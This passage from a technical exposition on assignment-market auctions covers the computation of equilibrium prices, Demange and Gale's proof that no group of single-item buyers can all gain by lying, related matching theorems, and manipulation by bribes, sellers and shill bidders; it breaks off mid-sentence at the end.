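The auction also cannot stop too early. Alaei and colleagues prove that at the lowest equilibrium, any k items with prices above their reservation prices have at least k + 1 buyers who would be happy to buy one of them. Intuitively, if there were only k such buyers, those prices could fall a little without attracting anyone new. If the auction stopped with the prices of k items still below p\*, these k + 1 buyers would want only those k items, since no other item would be cheaper than at p\*. The k items would then be overdemanded, so the auction would have continued.

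Choosing a minimal overdemanded set prevents the auctioneer from raising the price of a good that nobody has asked for. At prices of 0 and 0, the set {A, B} is also overdemanded, since three buyers want only A. If the auctioneer raised both prices together for as long as {A, B} stayed overdemanded, both would reach 5, and the auction would then end with A at 6 and B at 5, although nobody had asked for B.

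Minimal sets can be hard to compute, and the auction may take many steps. *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model* (Murota and Shioura, 2026) reviews two improvements. The argument that prices don't overshoot requires only that, for every non-empty subset Z of X, more than |Z| of the buyers who want only items in X want something in Z. Andersson, Andersson and Talman showed in 2013 that the auction can use any set X with this property. In 1988, Mo, Tsai and Lin had proposed raising prices on the largest such set each time, which is easier to find and leads to the fewest possible steps. In one of Murota and Shioura's examples, with three items and six bidders, this takes one step, while using minimal sets takes two.

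### The size of the steps

The proof assumes that values are multiples of the price step. Without this assumption, the auction can end above the lowest equilibrium prices, and Zhou and Serizawa (2021), in *Multi-object Auction Design Beyond Quasi-linearity*, prove that there is no limit to how far it can overshoot. Suppose two buyers both value A at 10.50 and B at 10, and prices rise in steps of 1. When both prices are 0, both buyers want A. When the price of A rises to 1, they both want B, and when the price of B also rises to 1, they want A again. The two prices keep rising in turn until they reach 11 for A and 10 for B, where A is left unsold. The lowest equilibrium prices are 0.50 for A and 0 for B.

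With quasi-linear utility, the auctioneer can avoid the problem by raising all prices in the overdemanded set at the same rate until some buyer's demand changes. In the example, the price of A would rise to 0.50, both buyers would become indifferent, and the auction would end. Alaei and colleagues note that this version is the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for the assignment problem, and that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the total number of buyers and items.

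Demange and colleagues also proposed a simpler auction that approximates the lowest equilibrium prices to any desired accuracy. It adapts Crawford and Knoer's salary adjustment process. A buyer without an item bids for one, displacing its current holder and raising the item's price by a fixed amount.

### Lowering prices instead

The auctioneer can find the highest equilibrium prices by starting high and lowering the prices of items that too few buyers want. A set of items priced above their reservation prices is underdemanded if it contains more items than there are buyers who want any of them. The auctioneer picks a minimal underdemanded set, lowers the price of each item in it by 1, and repeats. A proof like the one above shows that prices never fall below the highest equilibrium prices. In 2002, Sotomayor published a descending auction for buyers with unit demand.

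In the three-buyer market, suppose both prices start at 12. Nobody wants A until its price falls to 10, when buyer 1 is willing to buy it, and nobody wants B until its price falls to 7, when buyer 2 is willing to buy it. The auction ends at these prices, which are the seller-optimal equilibrium prices.

This looks like a separate auction for each item only because the two buyers want different items. If buyer 1 valued B at 9 instead of 6, buyer 1 would be the only one interested in either item at prices of 10 for A and 9 for B. The set {A, B} would then be underdemanded, and both prices would fall together to 8 and 7, where buyer 2 becomes interested too.

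### The value of one item more or less

With quasi-linear utility, there are also direct formulas for the extreme prices. Let V be the total value of the best assignment, V₊ the total if there were a second copy of some item, and V₋ the total if the item did not exist. With a reservation price of 0,

lowest price = V₊ − V, highest price = V − V₋.

In the three-buyer market, V is 17. A second copy of A would go to buyer 3 and raise the total to 22, so the lowest price of A is 22 − 17 = 5. A second copy of B instead would raise the total to 20, so the lowest price of B is 20 − 17 = 3. Without A, the best total is 7, from selling B to buyer 2, so the highest price of A is 17 − 7 = 10. Without B, the best total is 10, so the highest price of B is 17 − 10 = 7.

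Duality explains the formulas. In any equilibrium, the buyers' gains and the prices add up to V. If we delete an item with price p and keep the gains and the other prices unchanged, they still satisfy the dual constraints of the smaller market. They add up to V − p, so V₋ is at most V − p, and p is at most V − V₋. If we instead add a copy of the item at price p, the same reasoning shows that V₊ is at most V + p, so p is at least V₊ − V.

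The extreme equilibria reach these bounds. At the highest prices, according to Alaei and colleagues, any one item could disappear and the buyers could rearrange the rest without anyone being worse off. At the lowest prices, the market could absorb an extra copy of any item at its current price. Zhou and Serizawa describe why: from every item with a positive price, a chain of indifferent buyers leads to someone who has no item or to an item that costs nothing. The first buyer in the chain takes the extra copy, the next takes the item that the first gives up, and so on. (In this market the lowest prices are also the VCG payments.)

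The auctioneer can compute the lowest equilibrium price of every item, or the highest, by solving one assignment problem for the whole market and one more for each item.

### When utility is not quasi-linear

Without quasi-linear utility there is no total value to compare, so these formulas no longer apply. Checking for overdemanded and underdemanded sets still identifies equilibrium prices. *Walrasian equilibrium* (2025) notes that Mishra and Talman assume quasi-linearity in their model, but their proof of this test never uses it. Reaching the right prices is harder, because equal price rises can now change which item a buyer prefers. Prices may therefore have to rise at different and changing speeds.

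Even then, the auction may never finish. Alaei and colleagues give an example with three items and four buyers, only one of whom has utility that is not quasi-linear. This buyer's utility contains sine and cosine terms that oscillate faster and faster as prices approach a certain level. Demand changes infinitely often before prices reach that level, so an auction that recalculates at every change would run forever. Alaei and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but it means that a general proof cannot assume such an auction ends.

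Their own construction does without gradual price changes. It consists of two rules:

- To find a buyer's utility in the buyer-optimal equilibrium, remove the buyer, find the highest equilibrium prices in the remaining market, and let the buyer choose at those prices.
- To find an item's price in the seller-optimal equilibrium, remove the item and find the buyers' utilities in the buyer-optimal equilibrium of the remaining market. Ask each buyer what price for the item would leave them exactly as well off, and take the highest answer.

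To set the prices for buyer 1 in the three-buyer market, we remove buyer 1 and find the highest prices of A and B with only buyers 2 and 3 present. For the price of A, we also remove A. Buyers 2 and 3 then compete for B, its lowest price is 3, and buyer 2 gains 4. Buyer 2 would therefore pay up to 4 to get A instead, and buyer 3 would pay up to 5, so the price of A is 5. For the price of B, we remove only B. The lowest price of A is then 5, and buyer 2 gains 3. Buyer 2 would pay up to 4 to get B instead, and buyer 3 would pay up to 3, so the price of B is 4. Offered A at 5 and B at 4, buyer 1 takes A and gains 5, as in the ascending auction.

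Buyer 1 can take A because the other buyers can spare any one item at the highest prices. The method works with wealth effects because none of these steps adds or compares different people's utilities.

The method is slow because applying the two rules directly to ten buyers and ten items means solving more than 350,000 smaller markets, and that number grows exponentially with the size of the market. It is still much faster than combining Quinzii's existence proof with Scarf's algorithm, which Alaei and colleagues estimate would take 2 to the power of O(n!) iterations.

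### Buyers who want several items

Faster algorithms exist when utility departs from quasi-linearity in a simple way. Suppose buyer i pays qᵢⱼ(pⱼ) for item j when its listed price is pⱼ, and the graph of qᵢⱼ is made up of straight segments, as with tax brackets. In 1992, Alkan published an algorithm for buyers with unit demand that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

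*An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (Balkanski, En and Faenza, 2024) extends this to buyers who want several items and have gross substitutes valuations. The algorithm maintains an assignment in which every buyer has the best bundle of its size, and looks for a chain of swaps that would give some buyer one more item. If there is no such chain, it raises prices.

One of their examples shows how taxes complicate this. Buyer 1 pays double the listed price for item 1, buyer 2 pays double for item 2, and each pays the listed price for the other item. Both prices start at 0, both buyers are indifferent between the items, and each holds the item on which they pay double. If prices rise, buyer 1 will prefer item 2 unless its price rises at least twice as fast as item 1's, and buyer 2 will prefer item 1 unless its price rises at least twice as fast as item 2's. No price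 increase can meet both conditions, so the algorithm has to swap the two items first, after which the prices can rise together.

In *Ascending Auctions for Combinatorial Markets with Frictions*, Oki and Sato (2026) stay closer to a traditional auction. They compute prices first and the allocation afterwards, and they allow several units of each good. The auctioneer asks buyers which bundles they want and how many units of one good they would exchange for another, but never what anything is worth to them. The speeds at which prices should rise are the lowest equilibrium prices of an auxiliary market with unit demand. Computing these speeds takes strongly polynomial time, so the bound depends on the numbers of buyers and goods but not on the size of the values. Oki and Sato prove that the whole auction ends after finitely many rounds, a weaker guarantee than the polynomial bound of Balkanski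 and colleagues.

Oki and Sato describe their work as the first to compute the buyer-optimal equilibrium in markets of this kind. That claim now looks doubtful, because Balkanski and colleagues prove in the July 2026 version of their paper that their algorithm also ends at this equilibrium.

These results probably can't be extended much further. Balkanski and colleagues show that finding even one equilibrium becomes NP-hard if just one buyer has a budget, or if one buyer's utility from money has a single kink, even when an equilibrium is known to exist. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The hardness comes from combining budgets with demand for several items. When each buyer wants only one item, a buyer can hit their budget at most once for each item, and Alaei and colleagues observe that ascending auctions then finish almost as fast as without budgets.

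Some applications need only the assignment, not the prices. *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences* (Kawase and Sato, 2026) constructs an artificial market, with workers as sellers, to match workers to firms without payments. Unmatched workers move down their preference lists one level at a time, much as a descending auction lowers a price until somebody accepts. The procedure reaches the assignment of a seller-optimal equilibrium without computing prices, in at most as many rounds as there are worker–firm pairs.

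## Why can no group of single-item buyers all gain by lying?

At the lowest equilibrium prices, each buyer pays the VCG payment, which is the loss their presence causes the other buyers. A buyer's own report cannot lower this payment, so a buyer acting alone has no reason to lie. Groups require a separate argument because one buyer's lie can lower another buyer's price.

### One liar

In the three-buyer market, the lowest equilibrium prices are 5 for A and 3 for B. Without buyer 1, buyers 2 and 3 could get a total value of 12, with A going to buyer 3 and B to buyer 2. When buyer 1 takes A, their total falls to 7, the value of B to buyer 2. Buyer 1 therefore costs them 12 − 7 = 5, which is the price of A. Without buyer 2, buyers 1 and 3 could get 13. With buyer 2 present they get 10, so buyer 2 costs them 3, which is the price of B. Buyer 3 gets no item, doesn't reduce the others' total and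 pays nothing.

Leonard proved this equality in 1983, as Alaei and colleagues recount, for buyers with unit demand and quasi-linear utility. Demange and Gale credit both Leonard and a 1982 working paper by Demange with showing that no single buyer can gain by lying.

The equality follows from duality. Suppose all reservation prices are 0. Let V be the value of the best assignment, and W the value of the best assignment when buyer i is absent. In any equilibrium, buyer i gains at most V − W, for the same reason that an item's price is at most the value lost if the item is removed. At the lowest prices, the gain is exactly V − W. Alaei and colleagues show that any one buyer could then leave, and the others could rearrange the items without any change in prices. For example, if buyer 1 left, buyer 3 would take A at a price of 5, because buyer 3 was already indifferent. Buyer i therefore pays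 v − (V − W) for an item worth v to them. This equals W − (V − v), which is the value the others could have had without buyer i minus the value they get.

These payments amount to a personal price list for each buyer. Buyer i's price for an item is the highest total value the other buyers could get from all the items, minus the highest total value they could get without that item.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Best choice |
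|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 12 − 7 = 5 | 12 − 8 = 4 | A, for a gain of 5 |
| Buyer 2 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 13 − 10 = 3 | B, for a gain of 4 |
| Buyer 3 | 17 − 7 = 10 | 17 − 10 = 7 | nothing |

A buyer's report doesn't affect the prices in their own row. A lie can only move them to a different entry in that row, and a truthful report already gets them the best one. Buyer 1's row lists B at 4, although the market price of B is 3, because if buyer 1 pretended to want B, its price would have to rise to 4 before buyer 2 was willing to switch to A.

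The construction by Alaei and colleagues also gives every buyer such a list when utility is not quasi-linear. At the lowest equilibrium, a buyer then pays the highest price that the rest of the market would pay for the item.

### Why groups are a separate problem

Each buyer's price list depends on what the others report, so two liars might lower each other's prices, as can happen under VCG payments in other markets. Suppose buyer X wants A and B only as a package and values the pair at 10, while buyer Y values A at 4 and buyer Z values B at 4. If everyone is truthful, X gets both items. If Y and Z each claim a value of 10, they get one item each and pay nothing. Y pays nothing because the others' best total reported value would be 10 without Y, and they still get 10 with Y present, all from Z's report; likewise for Z. Both liars gain 4. Neither could have gained by lying alone, since a single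 liar would have paid 10 − 4 = 6 for an item worth 4.

In this market too, VCG payments prevent any single buyer from gaining by lying, so that property alone cannot explain why a group of single-item buyers can't all gain. A proof for groups has to use a property specific to markets where every buyer wants only one item.

### Identical items

Demange and Gale leave the case of identical items as an exercise, but a simple version contains the main idea. Suppose there are m identical items with reservation prices of 0, and more than m buyers. All items sell at the same price, and the lowest equilibrium price p\* is the (m + 1)th highest value.

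Suppose that a group lies and every member gains. Each member must then get an item at a price below p\*, because those who would have bought an item anyway gain only if it becomes cheaper, and the others value an item at p\* or less. But at least m + 1 buyers value an item at p\* or more, and there are only m items, so at least one of these buyers gets no item. This buyer has gained nothing, so they are not in the group and have told the truth. They reported a value above the new price and still got no item, so the outcome is not an equilibrium of the reported market.

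When the items differ, there is no single price or cut-off value. The proof still shows that the outcome leaves some honest buyer's demand unmet.

### Every expensive item has a rival buyer

The general proof relies on the same fact that kept the ascending auction from stopping too early. At the lowest equilibrium prices, any k items priced above their reservation prices have at least k + 1 interested buyers, meaning buyers who would be as happy with one of these items as with what they get.

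With quasi-linear utility, this holds because the auctioneer could otherwise lower all k prices by the same small amount. With wealth effects, lowering prices equally can change which item a buyer prefers, so Demange and Gale use a longer argument. Their argument is easiest to follow in terms of prices, for sellers who care only about money.

1. *If a market has at least as many items as buyers, some item costs only its reservation price in the buyer-optimal equilibrium.* Suppose instead that every item costs more. Then every item sells, so there are exactly as many buyers as items. Give each buyer an outside option slightly better than what they have now. The new market also has an equilibrium, and if the improvement is small enough, continuity keeps all its prices above the reservation prices. So every item still sells, every buyer still buys one, and nobody takes the outside option. The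 same prices would therefore be an equilibrium without the outside options. But they make every buyer better off than the buyer-optimal equilibrium does, which is impossible.
2. *Any k items priced above their reservation prices have at least k + 1 interested buyers.* Suppose only the k buyers who get them are interested. Treat these buyers and items as a separate market, with new reservation prices slightly below the current prices. The current prices are an equilibrium of this small market, and every seller strictly gains from them, so by the rural hospitals theorem all k items sell in each of its equilibria. In its buyer-optimal equilibrium, no item costs more than before, and by step 1 at least one costs less. Now return the small market to the large one. Its buyers are at least as well off as before, so they do not want the other items, and the price cuts are too small to tempt anyone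 else. This gives the large market an equilibrium with a price below the lowest equilibrium price, which is again impossible.

### The proof for groups

Let p\* be the lowest equilibrium prices for the true preferences. Suppose some buyers lie, the auctioneer carries out an equilibrium of the reported market, and every liar is strictly better off than at p\*. Let G be the set of all buyers who are better off, under their true preferences, than at p\*, and let k be the number of buyers in G. G contains all the liars and perhaps some honest buyers.

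1. Every buyer in G gets an item, and that item costs less than it does at p\*. Otherwise the buyer could have done equally well at p\*. The sellers are honest, so the new prices are not below their reservation prices. At p\*, these k items therefore all cost more than their reservation prices.
2. At p\*, at least k + 1 buyers are interested in these k items, so at least one buyer must be outside G. It follows that no outcome acceptable to the sellers can make every buyer strictly better off than the buyer-optimal equilibrium. This is Demange and Gale's Theorem 1, and it holds for any outcome that the sellers accept, whether or not it is an equilibrium.
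3. Take an interested buyer i outside G, and let j be an item among the k that would have made buyer i as happy at p\* as what they got. Item j is now cheaper, but buyer i is no better off than before. Buyer i would therefore strictly prefer to buy j at its new price, and could even offer the seller a little more. Buyer i and the seller of j form a blocking pair: both would be better off trading with each other.
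4. Buyer i is outside G, so buyer i did not lie, and neither did the seller. Their reports show that they would both rather trade with each other, so the outcome is not an equilibrium of the reported market. This contradicts the assumption.

Step 3 is a version of the blocking lemma. Demange and Gale state it with the sellers' utilities in place of prices, so their theorem also covers sellers who care whom they trade with. Their proof treats two cases, depending on whether the buyers in G trade with the same sellers in both outcomes. Counting the interested buyers handles both at once.

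The argument does not depend on what the liars report. They may invent any values, claim wealth effects they do not have, or pretend to want nothing, and the contradiction still comes from two people who told the truth.

In the three-buyer market, the honest outsider is buyer 3. Suppose buyers 1 and 2 lie together to raise their gains above 5 and 4. If buyer 1 still gets A and buyer 2 still gets B, the price of A must fall below 5 and the price of B below 3, and buyer 3 would then want an item too. If they swap items, buyer 1 must pay less than 1 for B and buyer 2 less than 4 for A, and buyer 3 would want A. Neither outcome is an equilibrium while buyer 3 reports truthfully.

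Buyer 1 can still help buyer 2 by lying. Suppose buyer 1 claims to value A at only 4.50 and B at nothing. Buyer 3 then gets A for 4.50, and buyer 2 gets B for 2.50 instead of 3. Buyer 2 gains an extra 0.50, but buyer 1 loses the entire gain of 5 from telling the truth.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem is stronger than group strategy-proofness of the buyer-optimal mechanism. Even if the liars could choose any equilibrium of the misreported market after submitting their reports, they could not all do better than in the buyer-optimal equilibrium under truthful reports.

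This also means that no group of lying buyers can all do better than in the truthful buyer-optimal equilibrium, whichever equilibrium the mechanism selects. For example, when an auctioneer sells a single item at the highest equilibrium price, the winning buyer can profit by understating their value, but cannot push the price below the second-highest value, which is what an honest winner would pay under the buyer-optimal mechanism.

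The proof requires unit demand, since step 1 matches k buyers with exactly k items. It also requires continuity and the existence of equilibria, including in the auxiliary markets with better outside options. It does not require quasi-linear utility, since it uses only each person's ranking of outcomes.

The theorem does not extend to the package example because the VCG outcome there is not an equilibrium of the reported market. Y and Z pay nothing for their items, but buyer X would want both at prices of 0. Under unit demand with quasi-linear utility, VCG payments are equilibrium prices, so an honest buyer cannot end up, like X, preferring something else at those prices to what she received.

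Demange and Gale's model treats buyers and sellers alike, so the same theorem holds for sellers who each have one item. If the mechanism selects the seller-optimal equilibrium, no group of sellers can all gain by misreporting. Suppose buyer 1 valued B at 9 instead of 6, which makes the highest equilibrium prices 8 for A and 7 for B. The two sellers might agree to claim reservation prices of 9 and 8. Only buyer 1, who wants one house, would still be willing to buy, so one seller's house would go unsold.

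### The older result without money

Four years earlier, Dubins and Freedman (1981) published a similar theorem for matching without payments in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*. In their model, students apply to universities with one place each. Students wait in a hall and enter a room one at a time. Each applies to their favorite university among those that have not rejected them. A university with two applicants keeps the one it prefers and sends the other back to the hall. When there are as many students as universities, the process ends as soon as every university has received an application. The result is the stable matching that is best for every student, and it does not depend on the order in which they enter.

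Suppose one student, called Machiavelli, follows a false ranking and starts applying only once all the other students have places. At that point exactly one university has no applicant, and the process ends when somebody applies there. Dubins and Freedman's main lemma is that if applications are added to Machiavelli's list, every rejection and application that the shorter list sets off still happens eventually.

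Now suppose that honesty gets Machiavelli their fifth choice and that a false list gets them something better.

- First remove from the false list every university that Machiavelli likes less than the one they end up with. This cannot cost them the place. If the shorter list led to a rejection there, the longer list would have led to the same rejection.
- The remaining universities are all among Machiavelli's true top four. An honest Machiavelli applies to all of those and gets rejected by each. By the lemma, everything that the false list sets off must happen by the time of the fourth rejection, including the application that ends the process.
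- But the honest process is still running at that point, because Machiavelli has yet to apply to their fifth choice. This is a contradiction, so the lie cannot work.

Dubins and Freedman extend the argument to several liars by letting them all wait in the hall, and conclude that colluding students cannot all get better universities. They had hoped to prove that if one liar does better, another must do worse, but Gale showed them a counterexample with three students. Students B and C both like university V best, and C's second choice is W. When everyone is honest, C ends up at W, but only after applying to V and causing V to reject B. If C applies to W straight away, C still gets W, and B gets V instead of B's second choice. So the theorem without money also establishes only weak group strategy-proofness.

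Neither theorem is a special case of the other, because Gale and Shapley's model rules out indifference, while Demange and Gale's theorem requires payments that can always make someone indifferent.

The blocking lemma links the two settings. In the version without money, which matches workers with firms, suppose that some workers prefer a matching to the worker-optimal stable one, and that everybody finds their partners in it acceptable. Then a firm that employs one of those workers in that matching and a worker who is not among them would both prefer to be matched with each other. Martínez, Massó and colleagues (2010), in *The Blocking Lemma for a Many-to-one Matching Model*, consider firms with substitutable preferences, which means that a firm still wants a worker when other workers become unavailable. They show that, on any set of such preferences, the lemma holds if and only if the worker-optimal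 mechanism is group strategy-proof for the workers.

Both properties can fail when firms hire several workers, even though each worker takes only one job. Substitutable preferences guarantee that a worker-optimal stable matching exists, but they do not guarantee group strategy-proofness. Martínez and colleagues prove that the lemma holds if firms' preferences are also separable up to a quota. Under such preferences, adding an acceptable worker always improves a firm's workforce until all its positions are full. A firm with two positions may still prefer its first and fourth candidates to its first and second, for instance because the top two have the same specialism.

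### Auctions in the laboratory

The theorem shows that no group of buyers can all gain by lying, but buyers may still lie. Several experiments have examined how such auctions perform when real people bid for at most one item each.

In *The Assignment Problem*, Olson (1991) compared a sealed-bid auction and a progressive auction, in which bids rise over time, with two mechanisms that did not use money. One of these let participants choose, and the other gave them chits to bid with. When competition for the same items was weak, the choice of mechanism hardly mattered. Under strong competition, the auctions were slightly more efficient, but the mechanisms without money left participants with a much larger surplus because they did not pay.

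Olson and Porter, in *An Experimental Examination of the Assignment Problem*, compared a sealed-bid variant of the Vickrey auction with an extension of the English auction. The English auction produced higher revenue and more efficient assignments, especially under strong competition. But under strong competition, both auctions left bidders with less surplus than a random assignment did. In the published study, *An Experimental Examination into the Design of Decentralized Methods* (1994), Olson and Porter again found that the auctions allocated items efficiently, while mechanisms based only on rankings did significantly worse.

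Efficient assignments are only indirect evidence of honesty, because if every bidder reported half of their true values, prices would fall but the best assignment would stay the same. *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019) measured honesty more directly in a different kind of auction, a Vickrey auction for multiple units. Only 20% of bids were truthful, but 47% were when the experimenters advised participants that the auction was strategy-proof. The experimenters gave similar advice in a pay-your-bid auction, where honesty is not the best strategy, to check that participants were not just trying to please them. The results suggest that many people do not recognise a strategy-proof auction by themselves, and that about half still misreport their values after being told.

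## Which manipulations remain possible?

When the auctioneer uses the lowest equilibrium prices, no group of single-item buyers can lie so that all of them gain. A lie can still help some members of a group without hurting the others. Sellers can often gain by lying alone, as can buyers who want several items. The table shows how three such lies affect prices and true gains in the three-buyer market.

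| Lie | Prices of A and B | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | Seller of A | Seller of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Buyer 3 claims to value both items at 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller of A claims a reservation price of 9 | 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Buyer 3 claims to value A at 9 | 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Buyer 1 gets A and buyer 2 gets B in every row, so the gains always add up to 17. The lies don't change this total, but they move a lot of money between people.

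### Help from losing bidders

Buyer 3 lowers the prices as much by reporting a value of zero for both items as by leaving the market. Buyer 3 gets nothing whether or not they misreport, so strong group strategy-proofness fails here, as it did with a single item.

Winners can also help each other. After buyer 3's lie, A still costs 1, because buyer 2 would prefer A to B at any lower price. If buyer 2 then claims that A is worth nothing, A becomes free too, and buyer 2 still gets B for free.

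The favour carries no risk for buyer 3 only if buyer 3 is sure to lose the auction. If buyer 1 unexpectedly stayed away, buyer 3 would get A for 1 and gain 4 by reporting honestly, but would get nothing by reporting zeros.

### Bribes

Buyer 3 has no reason to help for free, but buyers 1 and 2 together save 7 and can afford to pay. If each of them gives buyer 3 one dollar, all three are strictly better off, so the guarantee for groups holds only if buyers cannot pay each other. Buyer 1 could also pay the whole bribe, in which case buyer 2 would save 3 without contributing.

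Demange and Gale point out that when two bidders compete for one item, such a bribe can save them the difference between the lower of their two values and the seller's reservation price.

Could a different rule prevent such deals? Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting and no agent can pay another to misreport in a way that leaves both strictly better off. This requirement is modest because the only deals it rules out are those between two agents in which only the bribed agent misreports.

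Even so, hardly any rules satisfy it. Suppose that utility is quasi-linear, that there are finitely many possible allocations of the items, and that any possible valuation can change gradually into any other. Schummer proves that under a bribe-proof rule, no agent's payoff can then depend on what anybody else reports. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Change agent i's valuation by a tiny amount. Under a strategy-proof rule, the changed agent gets an option that the original agent also counted among the best available. So the original agent could have sent the changed report at no cost.
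2. If that report made agent j better off, j would have paid for it. Under a bribe-proof rule, then, no tiny change in i's report can make j better off, whatever valuation we start from.
3. Schummer also shows that j's payoff cannot jump as i's report varies. A continuous quantity that no small step can ever raise must be constant.

Equilibrium prices have to depend on rival buyers' demand, so no equilibrium-selecting mechanism is bribe-proof. The rules that are bribe-proof don't let buyers compete. For example, an auctioneer who owns both items could reserve A for buyer 1 at a price of 4 and B for buyer 2 at a price of 3. No buyer would have a reason to bribe another, but buyer 3 could never get an item, however much it was worth to them.

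Schummer also proves the stronger result that a bribe-proof rule must ignore the reports completely if each agent's valuation can favour any outcome over all the others. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, proves the same under weaker conditions. The example with reserved items shows that this conclusion does not extend to buyers who care only about their own item.

Schummer's definition describes a worst case, in which the two agents know each other's valuations and trust each other to keep the bargain. Without that knowledge, a buyer who offers a dollar to anybody willing to stop bidding may pay people who never meant to bid. Schummer recounts that Crémer built on this problem in 1996 to show that, when there are exactly two possible outcomes, some VCG mechanisms withstand deals between pairs of agents who do not know each other's valuations.

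*Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* shows, however, that simple bribing contracts can lead to collusion and inefficiency even if buyers are unsure of each other's values. The paper interprets this as showing that no efficient and strategy-proof auction resists very simple collusion among bidders.

### Sellers who ask for too much

Suppose the seller of A claims a reservation price of 9. A must then cost at least 9, and at that price buyer 1 would rather have B unless B costs at least 5. The lowest equilibrium prices in the reported market are therefore 9 for A and 5 for B. The lie earns the seller of A an extra 4 and the honest seller of B an extra 2.

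The seller of A can lose the sale by claiming too high a reservation price. If the seller claimed 10.50, nobody would buy A, and the seller would lose the gain of 5 from reporting truthfully. All three buyers would then compete for B, and its price would rise to 6.

The theorem for groups also covers sellers and limits such gains. If only the seller of A lies, that seller cannot get more than 10, the highest equilibrium price.

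Demange and Gale show that sellers can reach this limit if they know all the buyers' preferences and can talk to each other freely. In their Theorem 3, every seller reports the highest equilibrium price of their item as their reservation price, here 10 for A and 7 for B. The reports rule out lower prices and the buyers' preferences rule out higher ones, so the auctioneer has to use these prices even though the rule is to pick the lowest.

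These reports form a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of sellers can change its reports so that every member gains. If 10 and 7 were the true reservation prices, the seller-optimal prices would also be 10 and 7, and by the theorem for groups, lying could not make every member of a group better off. The auctioneer sees only the reports, so sellers with lower true reservation prices cannot all get better prices either.

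(At exactly 10 and 7, buyers 1 and 2 are indifferent between buying and going without, so the theorem needs ties to be resolved in favour of trade. A cautious seller would ask for slightly less.)

Demange and Gale's Theorem 4 shows that if sellers can misreport only their reservation prices, and never report less than the true ones, every Nash equilibrium gives all sellers their seller-optimal payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, no single seller can gain by changing their report. If the reported market allowed a range of prices for an item that sells, its seller could report a reservation price inside the range and get at least that price. The range must therefore be a single price in a Nash equilibrium. Overstated reservation prices never lower the top of the range, so this price is at least the true highest equilibrium price.

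The theorem fails if sellers can report less than their true reservation price, even though doing so either makes no difference to them or exposes them to a sale at a loss. In Demange and Gale's example, a single buyer values one house at 2 and another at 1, and both sellers have a reservation price of 1. The highest equilibrium price of the first house is 2. If the second seller claims a reservation price of 0, the buyer could gain 1 by taking the second house, so the first seller can charge no more than 1. Neither seller can gain by changing their report alone, and the second seller never actually has to sell at a loss.

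These theorems imply that an auctioneer who tries to favour the buyers by promising to use the lowest equilibrium prices will end up with the highest ones if the sellers know enough. By symmetry, well-informed buyers can bring about the lowest prices when the auctioneer promises to use the highest. Demange and Gale conclude that workers in a labour market that uses the worker-optimal mechanism should tell the referee their true demands but must keep them from the firms.

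### No rule protects both sides

Both sides of the single-item auction had a reason to lie under the midpoint rule, and at least one side has a reason to lie under any other rule for choosing an equilibrium. In a market with one buyer, who values an item at 10, and one seller, whose reservation price is 2, every mechanism that selects an equilibrium must choose a price p from 2 to 10 when both are honest.

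- If p is above 2, the buyer can claim a value x between 2 and p. The item must still change hands, because the claimed value is above the seller's reservation price, and the new price is at most x. The buyer therefore pays less than p.
- If p is exactly 2, the seller can claim a reservation price y between 2 and 10. The item must still change hands, and the price is now at least y.

Either way, somebody gains by lying, so no equilibrium-selecting mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides.

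The auctioneer could make honesty optimal for both sides only by no longer always choosing an equilibrium. For example, the auctioneer could fix a price of 6 in advance and let the two trade if both accept it. Neither report would affect the price, so neither side would gain by lying. But a buyer who values the item at 5 would leave without it, although it is worth 3 more to them than to the seller.

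Roth proves a parallel theorem for matching without money. No procedure that always chooses a stable matching makes honesty a dominant strategy for everybody. His proof uses three men and three women whose preferences allow exactly two stable matchings. Man 2 and woman 3 are partners in both. Men 1 and 3 prefer the first matching, which pairs them with women 2 and 1 respectively. Women 1 and 2 prefer the second, which pairs them with men 1 and 3 respectively. If the procedure chooses the first matching, woman 1 can submit a false ranking that leaves the second as the only stable matching. If it chooses the second, man 1 can submit a false ranking that leaves only the first.

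Here too, everybody can safely be honest if the matching doesn't have to be stable. One man could choose his partner first, the next could choose from the remaining women, and so on. The women's rankings would have no influence, so they would have no reason to lie. The result is Pareto-optimal, but some man and woman may prefer each other to the partners they were given.

A procedure that always produces stable matchings can at least confine the incentive to lie to one side, and can limit the lies on that side somewhat. Roth shows that under the procedure that favours the men, no woman has a reason to misstate her first choice. No stable procedure can extend this protection to everybody's second choice or any lower one.

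Roth suggests asking whose lies would be easier to detect. When students apply to colleges, the colleges' preferences are likely to be more regular than the students'. Many colleges, for instance, rank applicants by grades and exam scores. Courts can also examine whether the colleges' preferences are legitimate. It therefore makes sense to favour the students and watch the colleges. The same reasoning supports the buyer-optimal mechanism when an auctioneer sells their own goods and can commit to published reservation prices.

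### Buyers who bid for a seller

Even if the auctioneer can check a seller's reservation price, the seller can ask a buyer to lie, a practice auctioneers call shill bidding. Suppose buyer 3 claims to value A at 9 as a favour to its seller. The lowest equilibrium prices are again 9 and 5, as if the seller had claimed a reservation price of 9. Buyer 3 still buys nothing and loses nothing, and the seller can afford to pay up to 4 for the favour.

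No theorem about truthful reporting by one side of the market covers this agreement, because it is between a buyer and a seller. It violates strong group strategy-proofness for mixed groups even without a payment, and a payment lets both members strictly gain.

The favour is riskier than staying silent. If buyer 1 valued A at only 7 and the other values stayed the same, buyer 3 would win A and pay more than the 5 it is worth to them.

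### How much is there to gain in a large market?

A common reply is that these problems matter less when there are many traders. A single seller who lies can gain at most the difference between the item's highest and lowest equilibrium prices. If competition makes that difference small, the seller has little reason to lie.

Kanoria, Saban and Sethuraman (2018), in *Convergence of the Core in Assignment Markets*, study how fast the gap shrinks. They measure it as

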